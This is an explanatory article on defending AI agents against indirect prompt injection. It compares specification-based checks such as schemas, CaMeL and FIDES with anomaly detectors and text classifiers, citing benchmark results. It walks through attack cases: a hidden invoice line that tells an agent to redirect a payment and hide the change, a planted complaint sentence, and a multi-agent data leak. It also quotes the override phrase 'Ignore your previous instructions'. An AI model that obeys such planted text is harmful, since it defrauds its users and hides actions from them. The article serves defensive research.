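# Specification Checks and Anomaly Detection for Screening What AI Agents Read

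## How malicious content reaches an agent and where it can be screened

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system, and reading what those tools return. Much of what it reads comes from strangers, some of whom write text meant to make the agent act for them. Specification checks and anomaly detection are two ways of screening for such text, or for its effects. A specification check compares what the agent reads or does with a written statement of what the task allows. An anomaly detector compares it with a model of normal activity learned from examples. Both ideas come from computer intrusion detection, the practice of searching system logs and network traffic for break-ins, which dates from about 1980.

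### How a planted instruction takes effect

An agent works in a loop. The program that surrounds the model sends it the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and its arguments, for instance a search of the inbox for last week's messages. The program runs the tool and appends the result to the text the model has already received. The model then processes the longer text and writes either another call or a final answer. The record of calls, arguments and results is the agent's trace.

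Agents are vulnerable because they append what they read to the user's request. The model receives the request and an email from an unknown sender as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably keeps it from treating a sentence in the email as an order. Databases once had a similar problem, in which attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers dealt with it by sending the command and the user's data separately. Language models have no equally firm separation, although developers train them to resist instructions that arrive through tools.

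In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will read, and the instructions turn the agent to the attacker's goal. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls this agent hijacking. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the model. Attackers already try indirect injection on the open web. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

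*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such attacks still work, using a public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. Some of the agents used business or household tools, some wrote code, and some operated a computer by mouse and keyboard. Each scenario opened partway through a task, and the contestant could insert text in one place, such as the body of an email or a comment in a code file. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its answer to the user gave no sign of it. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, a little over 3%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants kept succeeding against each model at a roughly constant rate, so they were not running out of attacks that worked.

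These percentages do not estimate how often attackers hijack agents in ordinary use. Contestants could read the conversation up to the slot and knew the exact action they had to produce, which a real attacker would have to guess or find out. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on what an attacker can do in a single turn. However, the average includes many attempts by novices, and a few skilled contestants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so an expert might well do better than 3%.

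Newer models resist prompt injection better. According to Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against the earlier Opus 4.8 on a benchmark from Gray Swan, the security firm that ran the contest. They never succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average, while direct attacks generated by an automated attacker succeeded about 0.05% of the time. The companies ran different tests, so the numbers can't be used to rank the models.

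Repeated attempts can also raise an attacker's chance of success. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Opus 4.6, an older model, had a success rate of 17.8% on one try and 78.6% by the 200th in a graphical interface without added safeguards. In a constrained coding setting, the rate was zero. An attacker who fails with one email can usually send another, so there is reason to screen even when the success rate per attempt is low.

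### An invoice with a new bank account

In a hypothetical example, a small company gives an assistant access to its accounts inbox. Every Friday an employee asks the assistant to prepare payments for the week's supplier invoices. The assistant opens each email, reads the attached invoice, looks up the supplier in the company's records and drafts a payment for the employee to approve.

This week twelve invoices arrive, and one has an extra line in small grey type under the total. The line says the supplier has changed banks and instructs the reader to replace the account number in the supplier's record with a new one, pay the invoice there, and leave the change out of any summary. The new account belongs to the attacker. If the assistant complies, the employee finds twelve drafts with the right suppliers and amounts, and approves them.

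This attack is hard to screen because it looks ordinary. The assistant's job is to prepare payments, and the fraudulent draft is one more payment. Dziemian and colleagues likewise built their scenarios around harmful actions that are close to the user's task. In one, a user asks for urgent emails, and a spoofed marketing message instructs the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. Honest suppliers also change banks and may announce it on an invoice, so a screen that rejected every mention of new account details would stop the attack but also block some legitimate invoices.

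### Three places for a check

The company could check the content before the model reads it, the trace, or the next action before the program runs it.

A check on content inspects the email and its attachment before the program appends them to the model's text. If it works, the planted line never reaches the model. A written rule at this point might pass on only the supplier's name, the invoice number, the amount and the due date, and drop everything else, including the grey line. A learned detector might instead score the whole document for signs of an attack. Either way, the check has only the text to work with and no evidence of how the agent would have responded. Going by the contest's figures, most planted instructions fail, so many correct alarms at this point would be for attacks that would have failed anyway.

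A check on the trace examines what the agent has done so far. In a normal week, the trace shows the agent repeatedly opening an email, looking up a supplier and drafting a payment. In the week of the attack, a call that edits a supplier's record appears in the middle of this pattern. The edit is visible even if nobody recognises the grey line as malicious. But by then the edit has already happened, so the check helps only if someone can still reverse it or hold the payment. The check also has to be automatic. Agent interfaces often display the tool history, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that these logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

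A check on the next action holds each tool call until it has examined the tool and the arguments. Checking the tool alone would achieve little here, because the honest and fraudulent payments use the same tool and differ in the account number. A useful rule would compare that number with the supplier's record and block the payment if they don't match. It would have to use the record as it stood before the email arrived, because an assistant following the grey line would edit the record before paying. Some harm also involves no tool call. For example, if the attacker had only wanted the assistant to leave an overdue invoice out of its summary, every call could have been correct.

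A company can use a written rule or a learned model at any of the three points, but evidence that a method works at one point may not hold at another. For example, a detector that finds odd sequences of tool calls may be useless for finding odd sentences in an invoice.

### Signatures, anomalies and specifications

Intrusion-detection researchers classify methods by what the detector compares activity with. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson described the two oldest methods, one of which is signature detection. People decide in advance which behaviour is undesirable and store descriptions of it, and the detector searches for matches. This catches known attacks quickly but has difficulty with unknown ones, and the descriptions need frequent updates. For the invoice assistant, a signature might be a phrase such as "ignore your previous instructions".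 The grey line would pass because it contains no such phrase.

Anomaly detection treats whatever is unusual for a given user, computer or network as suspect. *Specification-based Anomaly Detection* (Sekar, Gupta and colleagues, 2002) divides the method into two phases. During training, the system learns a profile of behaviour in the absence of attacks. During detection, it flags any deviation from that profile. Because the method needs no description of an attack, it can catch new ones. But it also flags legitimate behaviour that did not occur during training, and what it catches depends heavily on which features the profile covers. A detector that had learned only the usual amounts and dates would not flag the altered invoice. Axelsson adds that an attacker may gradually shift the profile until his activities count as normal.

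Specification-based detection also flags departures from a norm, but people write the norm by hand. Sekar and colleagues write that specifications capture "legitimate (rather than previously seen)" behaviour. Each method can therefore flag something the other accepts. If a new supplier bills the company in a currency it has never paid in before, an anomaly detector may well flag the invoice, while a specification that permits any currency lets it through. If staff have accepted changes of bank account by email for years, a detector trained on those years will treat another such change as normal, but a specification that forbids changing an account on the basis of an email will reject it.

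Writing the specification takes work, and a looser one written to save effort lets more attacks through. Sekar and colleagues, who went on to combine specifications with learned statistics, had an easier task because they were specifying network protocols, which published standards already defined precisely. An accounts assistant has no such standard. Whoever writes its specification must also finalise it before the agent reads any untrusted content. If the assistant drew up its own rules after opening the invoices, the grey line could influence them.

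Many of the screens available for agents are attack classifiers, which developers train on labelled examples of both attacks and benign content. Anomaly detectors also learn from data and typically produce a score that the operator compares with a threshold, but under Sekar and colleagues' definition they train without attacks. The two methods are therefore likely to make different errors. An anomaly detector trained on a company's past invoices is likely to flag a harmless invoice in Finnish, with an unfamiliar layout, from a new supplier. A classifier may pass the same invoice because it resembles none of the attacks in the training set. If those attacks were mostly blunt commands, the classifier may also miss the grey line, which is worded as a courteous notice. An anomaly detector has some chance of catching that line if no past invoice contained an instruction to edit a record. None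 of these results is certain, and all depend on the training data.

The classifier relies on past attacks, which makes it closer to signature detection than to anomaly detection, although it can often recognise a rewording that matching a stored phrase would miss. So the standard argument for anomaly detection, that it needs no examples of the attack, does not apply to attack classifiers. Developers have to measure how well their classifier handles unfamiliar attacks.

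A model judge, which is a language model that the operator asks whether some content or action fits the user's request, is harder to classify. It works as a loosely enforced specification when it has a written policy to apply, but relies on its training when it has only the request. It may also have to read the attacker's text, which could contain instructions aimed at the judge as well as the agent.

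The older definitions were developed for network packets and system logs. They fit emails and tool calls well enough, but error rates measured on packets and logs can't be used to estimate the rates for an agent's inputs.

### Counting the errors

To test a detector, the company might collect 1,000 invoices, plant instructions in 100 of them, and count the alarms. These figures are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
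|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of screened items that are attacks (100 of 1,000, or 10%). The detection rate is the share of attacks that raise an alarm (90 of 100, or 90%). The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that raise an alarm (45 of 900, or 5%). Precision is the share of alarms that are attacks (90 of 135, or about 67%).

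Axelsson calls precision the Bayesian detection rate and writes it P(I|A), the probability of an intrusion given an alarm. The ordinary detection rate is P(A|I), the probability of an alarm given an intrusion. The two are easy to confuse because both fractions have the same 90 invoices in the numerator. The employee who handles the alarms cares mostly about precision. Precision also depends on the base rate, which the tester chooses in a test. Axelsson argues from this dependence that false alarms are the limiting factor for an intrusion detector.

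All four figures depend on whether the company counts each invoice, each tool result or each whole Friday run as one item. If a detector has a 5% false-positive rate per invoice and its false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in a benign run of twelve invoices is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%, so it would interrupt nearly half of all harmless runs.

The contest's success rates give the share of attempts that succeeded against the model, whereas a detection rate gives the share of attacks that a screen flagged. When the assistant reads the grey line and ignores it, the attack fails, but nobody at the company learns of the attempt.

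## The case for checking against a written specification

Specification-based detection grew out of a problem with privileged Unix programs. These programs run with the administrator's authority even when an ordinary user starts them, so an attacker who tricks one can take over the computer. Ko, Ruschitzka and Levitt (1997), in *Execution Monitoring of Security-Critical Programs in Distributed Systems*, assumed that each privileged program has a limited job. A program for changing passwords, for example, does not need to open anyone's mail. They wrote specifications for 15 privileged programs and compared each program's audit trail, the operating system's log of its operations, with what its specification allowed.

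The method suits rdist, a program that copies files from one machine to others. In plain words, a specification for it might have three rules:

- rdist may read the files it has to copy.
- It may create files in the directories it has to update.
- It may change the owner or permissions of a file only if it created that file.

Old versions of rdist updated a file by writing a temporary copy and then setting the copy's permissions by name. Between those two steps, an attacker could replace the copy with a link to the system's command shell. The program would then follow the link and change the shell's permissions, which let the attacker run commands as the administrator. The audit trail of this attack violates the rule on permissions, because rdist did not create the shell. The rule doesn't mention links or temporary files, so its author could have written it without knowing about the flaw.

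A specification check is wrong only where the specification differs from what is actually legitimate. It misses an attack if the specification allows something harmful, and raises a false alarm if the specification forbids something legitimate. When rdist updates a directory that nobody has touched for five years, the update passes because the specification allows it. If the specification allows everything legitimate, the false-positive rate is zero, however rare attacks are.

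Attackers who write to agents can also reword their text as often as they like. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, argue that inspecting content for malice "invites a fresh evasion for every detector". Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, cite attacks by Nasr and colleagues (2025) that got past a combination of two trained defences 100% of the time and past twelve other defences about as easily. A rule about where an account number may come from applies however the text is worded.

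Later work tested whether specifications deliver this in practice. Sekar and Uppuluri, in *Synthesizing Fast Intrusion Prevention/Detection Systems from High-Level Specifications*, aimed to stop intrusions before they did damage. They described intended behaviour as patterns over sequences of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. Uppuluri and Sekar (2001), in *Experiences with specification-based intrusion detection*, then tried such a system in a live 1999 evaluation by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and on recorded data from that year. They reported that it detected both known and unknown attacks with a very low rate of false positives, and that writing the specifications took "modest efforts". However, they were judging their own effort, and the attacks were staged.

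These systems screened what programs did, not what they read, and each program had the same job every time it ran. An agent's job changes with each request, but each request also limits what the agent needs to do. If an employee asks for payment drafts for this week's invoices, the assistant does not need to edit a supplier's record, just as rdist does not need to change the shell's permissions. Specifications for agents therefore mostly apply to one task or one tool, rather than to everything the agent might do.

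### A schema for what the agent may read

The simplest specification for content is a schema, which lists the permitted fields and gives each one a type and a test of its value. An invoice schema might require the invoice number to be at most 20 letters, digits and hyphens, the amount to be a positive number with two decimal places, and the due date to be a real date no earlier than the invoice date. Software checks each value and discards any content that has no field, such as the grey line in the altered invoice.

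*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) explains why checking against a specification should often work. Tools usually return more than the agent needs, and attackers tend to hide instructions in the surplus. The data the agent needs has a specific format, which instructions typically don't match. A value in the right format can still fail a test of logic, such as a due date that falls before the invoice date.

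The protection depends on how much each field can hold. A yes-or-no field carries one bit, and a choice among eight categories carries three. Neither can hold a sentence telling the agent to change a bank account, but a free-text "notes" field can, and an agent that read it would be as exposed as it was without the schema. A schema guarantees only that the agent receives values of the permitted form. Those values must also be enough for the task, as they are for most invoices but not for a request to summarise a long complaint.

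### A separate model that reads

Invoices come in many layouts, so something has to find the amount and the date before software can check them. A language model does this well, but the grey line can mislead it. The usual solution is to let the model read but not act, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023 as the dual-LLM pattern. A planning model receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls but never sees untrusted text, which goes to a reading model that has no tools.

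In *SPA* (2026), for example, the reading model receives a question from the planner and the data needed to answer it, but has no access to tools or to the plan. It must return exactly one object that matches a schema, and the programming interface enforces the match. If the model can't answer from the data, it must use a value that the schema reserves for failure, so it doesn't need to explain the problem in free text.

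Some tasks still need free text. An assistant may have to forward a summary of an email, for example, and a summary won't fit in a schema of short fields. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a solution, also Willison's, in which the program stores the reader's answer under a name such as `$VAR$`. The planner can tell a tool to send `$VAR$` to a colleague but can't read its contents. An instruction in the email may still corrupt the summary, but it can't make the planner send the summary to somebody else.

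The separation therefore protects the choice of actions but not the values the reader returns. If the reader follows the instruction in the grey line, it can return a false amount in the correct format, and the planner will pass it on.

### CaMeL: a program written before the data arrives

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, adds two things to the dual-LLM pattern. The planner commits to a complete program before the agent reads anything, and the system tracks where each value came from. For the invoices, the planner might write this:

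```
for email in read_inbox(since="Monday"):
    fields = reader("Extract the invoice fields", email.body, Invoice)
    supplier = lookup_supplier(email.sender)
    draft_payment(supplier.account, fields.amount, fields.number)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, runs these lines. It calls the tools, passes each email to the reader and stores the reader's answer in `fields`. It doesn't pass `fields` to the planner. The grey line in the email can't add a step that edits the supplier's record, because the planner had finished writing the steps before the interpreter opened the email.

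*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL then protects the values. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call. People write the policies as short Python functions. One might refuse to email a document to anyone not allowed to read it.

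CaMeLoT extends CaMeL by checking the planner's program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a diagram of every path execution could take and searches for a path that breaks a rule. One rule forbids sending money when either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. If the search finds a violation, the planner receives a description of the offending path and tries to repair the program. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

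*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent's actions stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can still influence which branch of the plan the interpreter takes, but it can't add a new one. Policies also protect against misuse of data values, if someone has written suitable ones.

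The guarantee depends on several conditions, one of which is that the user's request is trustworthy. If an employee pastes a paragraph from a supplier's email into the request, the planner receives that paragraph as an instruction from the user. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the initial prompt as one of three gaps, along with manipulated output and side channels, which are indirect ways for information to leak.

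Garby and colleagues found one such leak in the tracking. Suppose a program changes a public variable only when an account balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable keeps its old value, and anyone who sees it learns something about the balance. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when the program changes it, so the variable stays public when the balance is high. CaMeL has no proof that rules out such gaps. Garby and colleagues built an alternative, LLMbda, with a computer-checked proof that its tracking is sound. On a set of banking tasks, their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

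The guarantee also fails when agents hand work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. They hid an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent never read the summary, but it included the text in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted, so it also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. The repair, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the tags when data passes between agents.

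The measured drop in task completion under CaMeL varies a good deal. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks in which one agent delegates to four specialists. The share of completed tasks fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models and 13.4 points across the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points across all five models and by less than one more point for the strongest two. They first had to add each tool's output format to its description, because the planner writes code to handle results that it will never see.

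*SecureClaw* (2026), which describes a rival defence, reports a harsher result for CaMeL. Its developers adapted CaMeL's released code and ran it on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. SecureClaw completed 59 and stopped all but four attacks. The adaptation may account for some of the tasks CaMeL failed.

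Garby and colleagues report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completes. So the smaller losses that Peters-Gill and colleagues measured probably understate what a company would lose if it needed rules about payments.

CaMeL's measured benefit depends heavily on the model. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%, and multi-CaMeL cut it to zero. Most of the reduction came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against which 36.1% and 24.6% of attacks had succeeded. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without a defence. The researchers warn that the benchmark's attacks are fixed and that attackers who adapt to the model may do better, as the contestants in the public contest did. So for recent models, the case for CaMeL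 depends more on its guarantee than on its benchmark results.

Agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard are harder to plan for, because the planner can't know what will be on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote branches for many possible screens, such as one with a cookie banner and one without. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with about five for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of frontier models' performance on a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. Attackers could not insert new actions, but a fake cookie banner could still lead the agent down a branch that ended on a malicious site. Policies help little here, because a click has no fixed meaning that a rule could refer to.

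### FIDES: labels for trust and secrecy

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planner decide one step at a time and restricts it according to what it has read. FIDES gives every piece of data two labels. An integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. Combined data keeps the restrictions of all its sources. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary.

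The planner's conversation has labels too. At the start it contains only the employee's request, so it is trusted. When a tool returns an invoice, adding its text would make the conversation untrusted, so FIDES stores the text in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can then pass the variable to another tool unread, use a separate reading model to answer a question about it, or open it. Opening it makes the conversation untrusted from then on.

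Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against a policy. A consequential action, such as a payment, can go ahead only if the decision to take it came from a trusted conversation. The policy may also require some or all of the arguments to be trusted. A tool that sends data out can run only if every recipient is allowed to read that data. Costa and colleagues also allow for answers that can carry little information. If the reader can answer only yes or no to "Does this email ask for a meeting?", a policy can let the planner see and act on the answer, since one bit is unlikely to carry an injected instruction.

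Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which means that secret data can't flow directly to a place where an attacker could read it. An attacker who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer something from the sequence. Both the proof and the policy checks assume that the user, the models and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and both depend on accurate labels. If someone labels supplier emails as trusted, FIDES won't stop the grey line from steering the agent.

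Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Without policy checks, 152 attacks on the agent succeeded. With FIDES and its policies, AgentDojo counted three successes, but the researchers examined them by hand and concluded that none was real. They did not count attacks that FIDES had blocked, actions that the policy permitted, or changes to text that did not affect the agent's actions. The result is therefore zero policy violations, which is a narrower claim than zero harm. They had also marked every field used by the benchmark's attacks as untrusted, so the test could not show what happens when someone overlooks a source.

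Costa and colleagues also measured the share of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack:

| Agent (GPT-4o) | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding text in variables recovers much of the performance that an ordinary agent loses to the policy checks, except in travel, where many tools may run in an untrusted conversation anyway. A large loss remains, most of all in banking, where many tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy exists to prevent. The model also made mistakes with variables. A better model, OpenAI's o1, made fewer, and the travel figure rose from 41% to 68%.

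Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom had worked on FIDES, think such comparisons are unfair. Companies that deploy agents usually require a person to approve consequential actions, and the unprotected agent's score doesn't account for those approvals. They therefore counted the tasks each agent could finish without any approval. They assumed that an unprotected agent has to ask before every consequential action, while a protected agent has to ask only when a call fails its policy. With o3-mini, the unprotected agent finished 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks without approval, and FIDES finished 50.1%. Prudentia, a new version of FIDES that tells the planner about the labels and policies in advance, finished 59.1%.

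Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text before the planner opens it. If an email contains ten errands, the user approves the email once instead of approving each of the ten actions. This saves time, but the user has to notice any planted instruction in the email. The comparison favours FIDES only if the company would otherwise require approvals. A company that lets its agent act alone and accepts the risk would still see a drop in completed tasks.

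### A contract for the invoices

The accounts assistant is a good candidate for a specification because the employee makes the same request every Friday. Someone at the company can write the contract once, before any invoice arrives.

CaMeLoT's rule about sending money would block every payment, because the amount always comes from the invoice, which is untrusted. Under strict tracking, the recipient's account number is also untrusted if the assistant looks up the supplier by the name printed on the invoice. The number comes from the company's own records, but the invoice determined which record the assistant opened.

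The contract can determine the recipient by looking up the supplier from the sender's email address, which mail servers can authenticate. The amount needs an explicit exception with a limit.

| Part of the run | What the contract allows |
|---|---|
| Tools | Read the inbox, look up a supplier, draft a payment |
| Supplier | The record that lists the authenticated sender's address |
| Fields from the invoice | Number, amount, currency, due date, and a yes or no for "mentions new bank details" |
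| Bank account | Only the one in the supplier's record as it stood before the run |
| Amount | The invoice's figure, up to what remains on the purchase order |
| Summary | One line for each email, which software writes from the log |

If an invoice breaks a rule, or the answer about bank details is yes, the assistant drafts no payment and the summary lists the invoice for the employee to handle.

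The contract blocks the original attack at several points. The reader may receive the grey line, but its output has no field for passing the line on. The assistant has no tool that edits a supplier's record. Even if the reader follows the line completely and answers no to the question about bank details, the payment goes to the old account, because the contract takes the account number from the record. The instruction to leave the change out of the summary fails because no model writes the summary.

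The attacker gains nothing by translating the line into Finnish, phrasing it politely or hiding it in white text, because none of the rules refers to its wording. An instruction to email the supplier list to a stranger fails because the assistant can't send email. If the attacker invents a new supplier and sends a whole invoice from a new address, the lookup finds no record and the employee has to decide. An attacker who has broken into a real supplier's mailbox passes the sender check, but any payment still goes to the supplier's own account. An inflated amount that stays within the purchase order would get through.

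The contract also avoids some false alarms. A known supplier that bills in a new currency or changes its layout doesn't trigger a hold as long as the reader can find the fields. An honest supplier that changes banks does trigger a hold, but the employee can phone the supplier on a number already in the records and update the account by hand. Suppliers that send invoices through a billing service may fail the sender check until someone adds the service's address to their records.

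## The case for detectors that learn from data

The contract for the invoices works because the assistant needs only a few short values from each email. Suppose the employee instead asks it to read the week's customer complaints and report which to answer first. Customers describe their problems in any words and at any length, so the assistant has to read every complaint in full, and a schema of short fields doesn't help. One complaint might end with a sentence asking whoever sorts the messages to treat complaints about late refunds as settled. If the assistant obeys, the report will be wrong even though no tool call breaks a rule.

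A learned detector can at least examine that sentence. It can score any text or run without the company having to write new rules for each new request. *Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds that companies keep giving agents new tools and tasks, which leaves "a long tail of cross-step anomalies" that no single specification catches. An attacker can also spread an attack over several agents so that each step looks acceptable by itself. Whoever writes the rules has to foresee such combinations, while a detector may catch them because they are unusual.

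Detectors also interfere less with the agent's work. CaMeL changes how the agent plans, so it completes fewer tasks, while a detector leaves the agent unchanged and intervenes only when a score is high.

### Denning's assumption

The idea of detecting intruders by their unusual behaviour owes most to the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, who set it out in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She assumed that anyone who exploits a system's weaknesses has to use the system abnormally, so a record of normal use should be enough to expose them. Someone guessing passwords, for example, causes many failed logins. An intruder in a stolen account may log in at an odd hour and spend the session browsing directories, whereas the owner usually edits files.

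Denning also pointed out that even a very secure computer is vulnerable to insiders who misuse their privileges. Access rules don't stop them, because the rules permit what they do. A hijacked agent is much the same, since it acts with permissions the user gave it.

One of Denning's statistical tests tracks the mean and standard deviation of some quantity, such as the number of failed logins in a day, and flags any value more than *d* standard deviations from the mean. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, guarantees that at most 1/*d*² of normal values lie that far out. With *d* = 4, the false-positive rate is at most 6.25% for each quantity, as long as normal behaviour stays the same. The calculation uses no examples of attacks, so it can't estimate how many attacks the test will catch, which depends entirely on whether Denning's assumption holds.

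A detector that reads agents' traces works only if hijacked agents act differently from other agents. If it reads content instead, it depends on planted text differing from honest text, which is harder to count on because the attacker chooses the words.

### Text classifiers

Prompt Guard 2 is a classifier that Meta released in 2025 to detect attacks in text. It is a language model with 86 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and it assigns a label instead of writing a reply. It reads up to 512 tokens (word fragments), or a few hundred words, at a time, so operators must split longer documents into segments. For each segment it computes two numbers, *b* for benign and *m* for malicious, and the score is eᵐ/(eᵇ + eᵐ), which lies between 0 and 1. In examples from Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001 and a text that begins "Ignore your previous instructions"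 scores 1.000.

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* describes a detector trained on web text, harmless requests, public collections of attacks, synthetic attacks, and material from Meta's attempts to break earlier versions. Training also penalises extreme confidence on benign examples, which makes the model less likely to memorise them. Meta credits this penalty with most of the improvement over the first Prompt Guard.

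To measure the improvement, Meta set each model's threshold so that 1% of benign texts in a private test set raised an alarm. On English text, the first version detected 21.2% of attacks and the second detected 97.5%. Their results on a common summary measure, the AUC, were much closer, at 0.987 and 0.998. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign text. A detector can rank nearly all such pairs correctly and still give a few benign texts very high scores, and those texts determine how high the threshold has to be.

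Meta does not state what share of the test set was attacks. It also labels the test as direct jailbreaks, in which the user types the attack, so 97.5% is not a detection rate for instructions hidden in emails. AgentDojo is closer to that case, and Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2% of its attacks at a threshold that reduced the agents' usefulness by 3%. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary of Meta's results, reports that attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time without protection and 3.3% with Prompt Guard 2. Vaughan (2026), in *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI*, gives an attack success rate of 7.5% for a setting with minimal loss of usefulness.

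The classifier labels a text malicious only if the text explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The first version had a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it as "too broad to be useful".

### Activation probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes text. Abdelnabi and colleagues built one in *Get my drift?* (2025). They record the activations once when the model has read only the user's request, and again when it has also read the external document. Subtracting the first set from the second gives a vector, Δ, that represents the document's effect on the model. The probe multiplies each number in Δ by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. It learns the weights from labelled examples of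 documents with and without planted instructions, and the operator chooses the threshold for flagging a document.

Probes on a model's activations are attractive because an attacker can reword an instruction freely, but the instruction still has to change what the model is doing, and that change may be visible in the activations. However, companies that use a model through a provider's API usually can't read its activations. They would have to run a probe on a separate open model and hope that a document affects both models in similar ways.

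### Harmless instructions in content

Many content detectors look for instructions, on the theory that an email or a web page should contain only information. In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that honest content often contains instructions too. In their example, a writing assistant calls a grammar checker, which returns advice the assistant should follow, such as "use active voice for clarity". Invoices also contain instructions, such as "pay within 30 days" and "please quote the invoice number", and a detector that flagged these would stop nearly every invoice.

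Jia and colleagues therefore compare content with the user's request and sort it into three classes: content whose instruction conflicts with the request, content whose instruction supports it, and content with no instruction. Their detector, AlignSentinel, uses the model's attention, which measures how strongly the model connects one token with another. In a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer, each pair of content and request tokens yields 1,024 numbers. A small neural network processes the numbers for each pair, averages the results over all pairs and outputs a probability for each class.

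To test it, they used GPT-4o to generate data for 80 agents, ten in each of eight domains. Each agent had about 400 tool responses, of which 200 (50%) were attacks containing a conflicting instruction, 100 contained a supporting instruction and 100 contained no instruction. In each domain they trained on eight agents and tested on the other two.

They ran several other detectors on the same test, including Prompt Guard 2, the probe by Abdelnabi and colleagues, a text classifier by Chen and colleagues, and DataSentinel, a language model trained to detect injections. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the eight domains.

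| Detector | What it reads | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | Text | 0% | 0–30% |
| DataSentinel | Text | 0–48% | 69–100% |
| Abdelnabi and colleagues' probe | Activations | 1–37% | 61–90% |
| Chen and colleagues' classifier | Text | 0–3% | 83–100% |
| AlignSentinel | Attention | 0% | 99–100% |

Half of the benign responses contained an instruction, so a detector that flagged every instruction and nothing else would have a false-positive rate of 50%. DataSentinel came close in two domains, at 46% and 48%. Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms but missed most attacks, probably because few of the planted instructions openly told the model to disregard earlier ones. Its narrow focus on such explicit overrides does help it avoid flagging harmless text that resembles an attack. Mozilla.ai's *Prompt Guard* page reports a false-positive rate of 3.2% on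 NotInject, a collection of benign prompts containing words common in attacks.

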